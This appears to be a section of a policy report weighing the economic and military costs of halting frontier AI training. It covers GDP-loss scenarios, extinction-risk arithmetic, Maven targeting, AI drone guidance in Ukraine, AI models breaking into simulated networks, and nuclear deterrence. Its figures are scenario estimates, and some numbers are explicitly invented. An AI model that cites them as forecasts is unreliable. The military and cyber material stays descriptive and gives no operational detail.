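With the investor's three values for training dependence, the results are:

| Gain from AI by 2030 | Training dependence 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, 1.6% | $0.13 trillion (0.4%) | $0.27 trillion (0.8%) | $0.43 trillion (1.3%) |
| Substantial, 8.3% | $0.70 trillion (2.1%) | $1.4 trillion (4.2%) | $2.2 trillion (6.6%) |
| Extreme, 32.4% | $2.7 trillion (8.1%) | $5.4 trillion (16%) | $8.7 trillion (26%) |

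The percentages are shares of what GDP would be without AI. The largest loss is about 65 times the smallest. Differences in the size of AI's gain account for a factor of 20 in that ratio, and differences in training dependence account for a factor of about three.

Some of these combinations are much more plausible than others, because the more AI adds to GDP, the more of that gain depends on new training. In the earlier breakdown of the scenarios, existing systems could deliver at least 70% of the productivity effect in the modest scenario, but only a sixth to a third of it in the extreme one. The corners of the table with the smallest and largest losses are therefore more plausible than the other two, and averaging the whole table would hide that difference.

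A pause that began in December 2026 would cost little in its first year, because Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios arises after 2027. The figures in the table apply only once a halt has lasted long enough that better models would otherwise have come into wide use, and the losses would keep growing after 2030. If the agreement slowed progress to a quarter of its normal speed instead of stopping it, some of the training-dependent gain would still arrive by 2030.

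In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, which gives some idea of what voters might think they were giving up in a pause. The typical answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, where the loss is about $1.4 trillion a year at a training dependence of 0.5. About a tenth of respondents hold views that fit the extreme scenario.

### The price of a month

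Another kind of restraint would let AI assist people but never replace them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated such an economy 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045 and compared it with one in which AI agents can do whole jobs, carry out research and copy themselves. Growth averages 2.0% a year with assistants and 5.8% with agents, and by 2045 the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as large.

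A few runs with very high growth raise those averages. The median growth rate with agents is 4.6%, which over twenty years makes the economy about 65% larger than the one with assistants. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support, and Sytsma varies that number a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence on it. The simulations also assume that AI is safe and that displaced workers easily find new jobs, so they are more useful for showing what might be at stake than for predicting it.

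Growth barely improves when AI agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, but when they make up 90% or more, growth by 2045 is over 25 percentage points higher than with assistants alone. Under an agreement that limited AI to a minority role in laboratories, states might therefore forgo nearly as much growth as under one that kept it out.

Sytsma also estimates the cost of delay directly, by valuing the arrival one year earlier of AI agents that can copy themselves. In the median run, at a discount rate of 8%, that year is worth 60% of annual GDP. Spread evenly, that is 5% of annual GDP, or about $1.4 trillion, per month. The year is worth less than 20% of annual GDP in the lowest 5% of runs and more than 380% in the highest 5%.

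The calculation moves the whole economy forward by a year, so it counts ordinary growth as well as growth from AI. The same method would give roughly 20% for an economy with no AI growing at 1.8%. About a third of the median value therefore comes from ordinary growth, and without it a month of delay might be worth nearer $1 trillion.

### Whether lost growth compounds

Some opponents of a pause think such figures still understate the damage, because AI may come to drive almost all growth. If machines do most research, stopping AI would nearly stop technological progress. One critic compares a pause now to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most of the inventions that followed.

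The comparison is fair if the pause lasts for decades. For a short pause, it helps to separate lost output from delay. If a pause delays growth of 30% a year by two years, output afterwards stays 41% (1 − 1/1.3²) below where it would have been. The gap in dollars widens as the economy grows, but people reach each level of income exactly two years late. The delay lengthens only if growth resumes more slowly than before. This happens in the investor's model, where AI revenue reaches in 2040 the level it would otherwise have reached in 2034 or 2035, so a two-year pause becomes a delay of more than five years. Governments worried about compounding should therefore consider the rules that follow a pause as well as its length.

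People also disagree about how much growth a pause would prevent. One reply to the critic is that even if AI's basic abilities froze at their 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year as engineers put existing AI into robots. The critic doubts this, partly because developers train robots in simulations that need a lot of computing, so limits on chips would slow robotics too. They disagree about how much progress in physical work depends on further training, and there is hardly any evidence on this yet.

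Lives lost during a delay are harder to dismiss than lost income. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations, or doubts that superintelligence could end ageing and disease, would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

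The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this trade-off in a 2026 analysis of when to develop superintelligence. Both his analysis and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treat another month of waiting as worthwhile if the safety it adds outweighs the danger people face in the meantime. Bostrom also considers development in several phases, where a later pause can be worth more than an early one, possibly because researchers learn more about safety from systems close to the dangerous ones.

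Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the condition to a company that divides its computing between serving customers, safety research and building better models. At full speed, the company goes from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one alternative, it first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows the same development path while its spare computing still goes to safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of the service over five years.

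The five-year loss is small because computing in the model doubles every six months, so most of the value to customers comes near the end of the five years, when the company has far more chips. A company that starts a year late can also repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing instead of half. A freeze on chips would remove both advantages. The risk figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the 13% illustrates a mechanism and should not be treated as a forecast.

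Bostrom also lists harms a pause could cause beyond the delay. Governments might pause too early, gain little and then refuse to pause again when it would help more. Work could move into military laboratories or less cautious countries. Chips and better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and make progress afterwards dangerously sudden. The pause could also cause a recession, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

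Supporters of a pause object that most of these harms would come from a pause that fails, and that economies prospered before advanced AI existed. But a government has to allow for the chance of failure, so its estimate should include these harms. Past prosperity also doesn't mean that an economy could stop a building boom painlessly, although the first-year loss of demand estimated earlier, 1–2% of GDP, is closer to a mild recession than to a collapse. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a better reply to the concern about sudden progress after a pause. It argues that the danger depends on both how fast AI advances and how well people can control it when the rush begins, and that the pause would have given them time to learn.

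### What a society should pay to avoid extinction

The costs of restraint need to be weighed against its benefits. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, starts from the $10 million value that American regulators generally place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual American GDP per person, about $86,000.

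For some 340 million Americans, each percentage point of extinction risk avoided would be worth $34 trillion. Dividing the losses above by that sum gives the cut in risk at which they would break even:

| Forgone value | Amount | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year in 2030, smallest loss in the worked example | $0.13 trillion | 0.004 percentage points |
| One year in 2030, largest loss | $8.7 trillion | 0.26 percentage points |
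| No autonomous AI until 2045, by Sytsma's most cautious valuation | $32 trillion | 0.9 percentage points |

Sytsma's estimate is 1.2 times a year's GDP. It rises to 2.8 times for a less risk-averse planner, who gives more weight to the few runs with enormous growth. The estimate excludes everything after 2045.

By this arithmetic, even the largest yearly loss would be worth accepting for a cut in risk of about one in 400. But the $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks and applies poorly to large ones. It implies that every American should pay $1 million, more than eleven years of GDP per person, to avoid a 10% risk. The table also assumes that a pause reduces the danger. A pause that pushed development into secret laboratories could increase it, in which case no loss would be worth accepting.

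Jones addresses part of this uncertainty with 10 million simulations that use different assumptions about the risk, its timing and how well spending reduces it. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is slightly more than 8% of GDP a year, and in some cases over 20%. In about a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the danger is negligible or the spending would not help. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP at the height of the COVID pandemic to slow a disease that killed around 0.3% of those infected. If a pause reduced risk as effectively as the spending in these simulations, 8% of GDP would cover the loss in every scenario of the worked example except the extreme one.

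An earlier model by Jones asks how long society should run a technology that brings both growth and a yearly risk of extinction. If *g* is the growth rate with AI and *δ* the yearly risk, people should keep AI running until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g* / *δ*

According to surveys, the left side is about 6 in the United States, and it rises as people get richer and have more to lose. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. Under another standard formula, in which the benefit of extra income shrinks faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with about a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, which is below the left side, so they should never switch AI on. The answer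 depends heavily on how much people want to be many times richer, and no government has had to find that out.

One extension of this model adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With 30% growth from AI, the pause leaves people slightly worse off in most versions, because it delays the growth and reduces the risk only a little. The losses are around 0.4% of the value of the future, while the largest gain is over 3%.

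Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) offer a different argument for going slowly. According to Sytsma's summary, they argue that gradually adopting a technology that raises productivity but might cause disaster can be the best policy, because it gives society time to learn about the risks. This argument concerns adoption, which a compute cap would not limit, and only partly applies to training. People learn about the dangers of AI largely by using it, so during a pause they would learn a good deal about existing models but much less about the ones they had put off building.

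## Military value seen in wars, exercises and cyber tests

Economists can state a loss in dollars, but armed forces report AI's benefits in units that can't be added together, such as staff per headquarters, hits per drone or networks broken into. Most of these figures come from people who build or use the tools. Taken at face value, the figures show gains of five, ten or even a hundred times, far more than the productivity studies find. But much of the gain comes from small, cheap software that a compute cap would not restrict, with cyber attack the clearest exception.

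### Targeting with fewer people

Before an army strikes a target, someone has to find it among masses of images and intercepted signals, check what it is, decide whether a strike would be lawful, choose a weapon and get approval. The Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon by the software company Palantir, lets staff carry out these steps on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, staff check the marks, and the software ranks the forces that could strike each target.

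The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progress from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

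A hundredfold saving deserves some suspicion. Probasco interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, so the comparison presumably comes from people who had built the system or championed it. The study was meant to explain how the corps got its software, and it deliberately omits operational details. Practice targets also don't hide or shoot back as an enemy would.

AI doesn't account for the whole saving either. The corps had much better satellites and networks than its predecessors in Iraq, and most of the time Maven saves may come simply from bringing data together. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalls in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software had merely eliminated the collecting,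 each analyst could have done 33 times as much analysis, and only a further factor of three would be due to AI. Cukor was speaking loosely, but ordinary software could clearly account for much of the gain.

CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. CSIS drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents and does not explain how it estimated the earlier rate. It also cites an anonymous intelligence official who said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster.

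Multiplied together, those factors would make targeting 50 times faster, yet the number of strikes rose only tenfold. Both claims could be true if aircraft, munitions and commanders' approval, rather than headquarters staff, now limit the number of strikes. The number of targets struck is also a poor measure of what the strikes achieved.

Results from the first day of a war probably overstate how well such software works, because planners have had time to study targets that mostly stay put. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with developers to improve it. An enemy can also degrade performance deliberately by using decoys.

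Only part of Maven depends on frontier companies. Its computer-vision models often learn from specialised military images, while its language models have come from Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude became available on classified networks through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Whatever Claude contributed in Iran came from models that a cap on new training would leave in place. The Pentagon has since quarrelled with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting another company's model to classified systems takes a lot of work. A more capable model would not solve this adoption problem.

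Payroll savings are a poor measure of Maven's military value. If each of the 1,980 people no longer needed cost $150,000 a year, the smaller cell would save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Army leaders want the software for speed, which nobody has put a dollar value on. They hope units using it will make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour.

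The evidence on planning and logistics is thinner. Leaders of an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division told DefenseScoop that AI tools their own unit built inside Maven reduce staff work by pulling together personnel and equipment records. If they are right, the gain comes from models the army already has.

### Guidance for drones

Most cheap attack drones in Ukraine miss. Pilots steer them by a video link, which Russian jammers often cut in the last 200–300 metres before a valuable target. Guidance software lets the pilot select the target from farther away and hand over control. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone, so the drone no longer needs the video link.

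Such software raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate, but only one or two at 75%.

These rates come from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Agreement among several interviewees gives the rates some support, but less than a controlled trial would, and some of the companies sell the software. Skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so the software roughly doubles their success rate, while it multiplies an ordinary pilot's by five. An army short of trained people gains most from the improvement in ordinary pilots, because soldiers can learn the automated mode in a day or less. A hit may also do limited damage, since the software can usually steer a drone into a tank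 but not into its weakest point.

For drones, a rough calculation in money is possible. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50–100. Suppose the drone itself costs $500 and the module $75:

| | Success rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 15% | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot | 40% | $1,250 |
| Any pilot with the module | 75% | $770 |

For an ordinary pilot, the module would pay for itself at any success rate above about 17%, so it could still be worth buying even if Russian countermeasures cancelled nearly all of the improvement. For a skilled pilot, the success rate would have to be above 46%. These estimates don't include the value of the ground that Ukraine holds as a result.

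Ukraine's armed forces began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but ordered only 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones built that year. Claims about drones in general are therefore poor evidence about AI. An article co-written by Schmidt (2025), who discloses investments in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, attributes 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles to drones. Human pilots probably steered most of those drones all the way to the target.

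AI guidance then reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026, according to the military news site Trench Art. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that it was combining automation with long-range strikes on Russian supplies up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The ministry has an interest in reporting success, though Trench Art also describes AI guidance as a large improvement against jamming.

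How long the advantage lasts is less certain. Russia uses decoys and camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their models to recognise targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023. Encryption makes Ukraine's software harder to copy than its hardware, which an enemy can reproduce within weeks. One Ukrainian source quoted by Euromaidan Press says the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling, but this refers to drones in general, and AI-guided drones might still do much better than others.

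Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Russia has invested heavily in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, though the Kyiv Independent reports that their cost has risen steeply with the price of cable. The value of AI guidance is what it adds beyond such alternatives. Part of Ukraine's advantage may also come from better organisation, since the newspaper blames some of Russia's drone problems on a reorganisation that took drone units away from front-line brigades.

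### Breaking into computer networks

Cyber capability depends much more on the newest models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. Less than eight months later, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had stronger security controls and no planted way in.

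Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute worked with a security firm for five months to design, build and secure the network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Because the institute has no model to sell, its evidence is more independent than most of the battlefield claims.

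The test still left out important parts of a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The AI Security Institute said its earlier simulations also lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. A defender who noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack could disconnect the affected machines. The results therefore don't show how likely an attack would be to succeed against a well-guarded military network.

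The institute also switched off the safeguards that block misuse of the public version. That makes the test unrealistic as a measure of the danger from ordinary customers, but it is probably the right choice for judging military value, since a government could ask a developer for a version without the safeguards.

Another set of tests shows a smaller improvement from one model generation to the next. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The jump from no successes to complete success in the institute's test may partly reflect the use of a single network whose difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities.

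Real-world attackers have not needed the best models. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Much of what criminals and hostile states now gain from AI is therefore speed and lower cost, which a compute cap would not take away.

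Any lead in this field may also be short. By August 2026, the best open models matched the cyber performance of frontier models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The institute warned that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps made in spring 2026.

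Defenders also adapt. Once a software company fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it on updated machines, however good their AI. By September 2026, software companies had been issuing fixes at record rates, and officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow.

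Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* tries to provide a common scale with its Cyber Weapon Index. The index scores models on finding software flaws and on carrying out operations in a live environment, using network records instead of the models' own accounts. A government could use such scores to compare two models, but not to decide how many missiles a better model is worth. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and its argument that the United States must keep an advantage in cyber defence suits its business.

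### Which military gains restraint would forgo

Almost any agreement on frontier training would still allow work on drone guidance. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, often starting from free software, and run them on inexpensive chips. Training such models should take far less than 10²² operations, and even Scher and colleagues' treaty leaves training below that threshold unrestricted. Ukraine and Russia could therefore keep improving their drones throughout a halt.

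Targeting software would also keep most of its measured gains, since they come from existing computer vision, combined data and existing language models. A halt would prevent later language models from improving it further. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, negotiators would have to decide whether choosing missile targets counts as a safe use of existing models.

States would forgo much more in cyber operations. If OpenAI had stopped after GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had no model known to be able to break into the institute's hardest network. A halt in December 2026 would come too late to remove that ability, but it would forgo the next advance, perhaps to models that can beat an alert security team. Even a one-year delay could forgo a large gain in capability, given how far the models advanced between April and December. Whether several more advances of that size could give a state dominance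 over a rival is a separate question.

A government would recover part of that loss if the halt also bound its rivals. If Chismon is right that AI helps attackers more than defenders, such a halt would spare the government's power stations, banks and ministries from attacks that its rivals' next models would have made possible.

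## Arguments about decisive military advantage

The largest claims about AI's military value concern systems that nobody has built. Proponents think the first state with far superior AI could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a military lead large enough to impose terms on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. No war or test can settle this in advance, so the case rests on argument, and it is weakest on how a state would escape nuclear retaliation. But a government can still judge that even a small chance of a decisive advantage outweighs the economic losses from restraint. Whether that chance favors restraint depends on which other states also restrain their AI development.

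### From an AI lead to dominance

Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a "decisive strategic advantage". He reasoned that once AI can improve itself, progress may become so fast that a project a few months ahead goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before its rivals begin the same transition. The leading project could then stop them from ever catching up.

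Later writers tried to specify what the advantage would be. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators what Washington would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre and Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, list "wonder weapons" as one of five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks) could bring. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the usual examples are a cyberattack that disarms an enemy, sensors that reveal all its nuclear weapons, and AI that outthinks its commanders. Instability is another of the five problems. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that easing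 one problem can worsen another. For instance, a state that rushes to get the wonder weapon first makes the race more dangerous.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if a state made a bid for sole dominance, its rivals would stop it through sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

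An AI lead would be decisive only if it lasted long enough to use, the leading state could quickly turn software into weapons and operations, its rivals had no effective countermeasure, and the state found a way around nuclear retaliation.

### A lead long enough to use

In mid-2026, open Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best American ones, according to estimates in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. The article calls such a lead almost meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI.

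That judgement assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its present speed. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But a rival that went through the same acceleration six months later would soon have the same systems. The leader would therefore have to do something irreversible within six months, or use its AI to hold the rival back. Theft could shorten that time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and China would presumably do the same if the United States were first.

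Rivals might also attack the leading state. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a trailing state may strike while it still can if it expects a sudden and permanent loss of power, but if AI brings gradual gains, it loses more by fighting than by falling somewhat behind. Rapid progress would therefore make a short lead valuable but also give rivals a reason to attack the leader's data centres.

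But sabotage has to come early. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the systems that matter. The trailing state also has to notice in time, which could be difficult if the leader were only using AI to read satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects.

### Turning software into weapons

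A state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, and CNAS expects that some of these efforts would fail or cost more than the alternatives. Cyber operations need the least additional work because the model itself carries out the attack, as it did in the British tests, whereas satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors have to be built in factories.

Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much aerospace work is done at a desk. The evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on making and launching the product.

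If AI made all the research and office work free, total costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs, which include welding, materials and launch crews, to fall by some 70–80%. Pimpale responds that suppliers' prices also include a lot of desk work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But that gap exists partly because manufacturers make so few of them. A state that built tens of thousands of interceptors would also spread its research costs over all of them, so AI would save less on each.

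History also gives reasons to doubt that the inventor of a technology gains the most from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces benefit from an innovation if they can pay for it and are willing to reorganise around it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies made greater use of it. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain before the First World War largely by spreading new ways of making machinery across its industries, although German firms led in chemicals.

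JPMorganChase sees the same two approaches in AI, with the United States relying on frontier capability and China on rapidly adopting cheaper models that are good enough. If Horowitz and Ding are right, much of AI's military value will come from adoption, which a cap on training would not restrict. Scharre (2026) also doubts that the United States can repeat its long leads in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because drones and AI spread too easily. During the war with Iran, cheap drones and AI helped the much weaker country threaten American forces far behind the front.

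These precedents all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI system that could rewrite an air force's software and train its staff might greatly shorten the learning period, but it would have less effect on how long generals and legislators took to trust it.

### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

A nuclear state deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways an attacker could defeat this capability: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks its leaders would use to order retaliation, or shoot down whatever they launched. They expect AI to help with each of these, but not enough to make a first strike safe.

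Submarines are the hardest targets because radar hardly works through seawater and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater without hearing each other. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) explains that American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they mostly stay close to home, where aircraft, mines and other ships protect them. Better sensors would be easier to install there than off an enemy's coast. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect these submarines more than it threatens them, and to keep them reliable for at least 20 years.

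In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies in this debate and found only one that would improve detection, the use of AI to pick out a submarine's sound from background noise. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Pimpale would combine several methods to find and follow submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and certain lasers can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, also warns that hiding submarines may become impossible. David Stupples, quoted by Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent by the mid-2030s. The same article mentions Chinese claims that a new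 detection system could cut enemy submarines' chances of survival to 5%. Two analysts at a British defence institute replied that this would take several layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on what each submarine sounds like.

Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger argument about known technologies, because they address the noise, distance and countermeasures that the more alarming forecasts tend to overlook. Neither can rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, and the case for a decisive advantage depends on AI finding such methods.

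An attacker would also have to find every submarine. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all ten is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Even if the chance of destroying each submarine is 99%, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The calculation treats each hunt as independent, but one decoy might fool every sensor of the same type, or one breakthrough might expose the whole fleet.

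Missiles on land are more exposed. Lieber and Press (2017) found that accurate weapons and better sensors had already undermined hardening and concealment, the two traditional ways of protecting them. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that the United States was getting better at finding such launchers. AI suits this task because there are far more satellite images than analysts can examine, and plenty of pictures of the trucks to train models on.

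The defences are cheap, though, and don't require good AI. A state can hang netting over its roads, build dummy trucks, drive faster or move under cloud. The attacker has to overcome all of them within minutes or hours, while also dealing with the submarines.

### Missile defence and command networks

If a few missiles survived, the attacker might try to shoot them down. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a national missile shield of the kind President Trump calls Golden Dome would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years, with more than 60% spent on 7,800 interceptors in orbit, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Those interceptors could engage only ten targets at a time, partly because most of them would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment.

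The interceptors cost more than $70 billion for each of the ten missiles the layer can engage at once. If AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the figure would still be over $7 billion, and a rival could add another missile for a small fraction of that. Pimpale is right that the cost-exchange ratio is what matters, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel each weapon the other adds. But on these figures, a tenfold saving isn't nearly enough to make the ratio favor the defender.

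Such a shield would be more useful against what remained of an arsenal after a first strike. Even then, if one of Russia's newest submarines survived with its 16 missiles, it could launch more than the orbital layer could handle. Ground-based interceptors would not stop the rest. The American Physical Society, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, found that the current American system could reliably stop only the simplest small attacks within the next 15 years. AI might get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would need realistic data, and rivals could disguise their missile tests to mislead it.

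Cyberattacks on command networks are harder to judge. Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, though they might only delay the response. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attacker cannot test an attack on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Pimpale, too, thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, but expects it could confuse them.

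Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger a response if its leaders were dead.

### Whether a leader would act on it

A president would have to trust a computer's conclusion that it had found every weapon, and the country would be at risk if that conclusion was wrong. RAND has been running exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the senior officials who advise the president and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Researchers can use such exercises to study how people reason under pressure, but not to test whether the weapons would work.

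Strategists also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal an attacker needs to destroy. Many academics think destroying 90% is pointless if the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long planned on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view prevails, AI could give a state leverage well before that state could count on destroying an entire arsenal.

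Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which might weaken the taboo against using them. That estimate depends on the strike going to plan, because a single submarine that escaped would still put the attacker's cities at risk.

Stronger states have often failed to make weaker ones obey. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it do much against its will.

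### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Countermeasures work only if a state uses them soon enough. Soviet submarines were noisy for part of the Cold War, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked them better than people generally realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy expects similar periods of vulnerability whenever AI advances faster than rivals adapt.

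A very fast acceleration in AI would make its military uses more dangerous. Huge satellite fleets and missile shields take years to build in plain view, which gives a rival time to respond, but better analysis of existing intelligence could arrive overnight and in secret. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that such a leap could change their conclusion. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and expects AI beyond human ability to overturn strategic thinking altogether within about a decade. If that happens, today's lists of decisive weapons and countermeasures would be of little use.

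### When both rivals stop

Nearly all of these arguments concern relative gains. If an agreement stops both sides, each forgoes better weapons, but neither has to face the weapons that the other would have built. A simple index of military capability illustrates this, with invented numbers:

| | Leading state | Trailing state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, or later if both stop | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
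| No agreement, both improve equally | 400 | 320 | 1.25 |
| No agreement, the leader pulls away | 400 | 200 | 2 |

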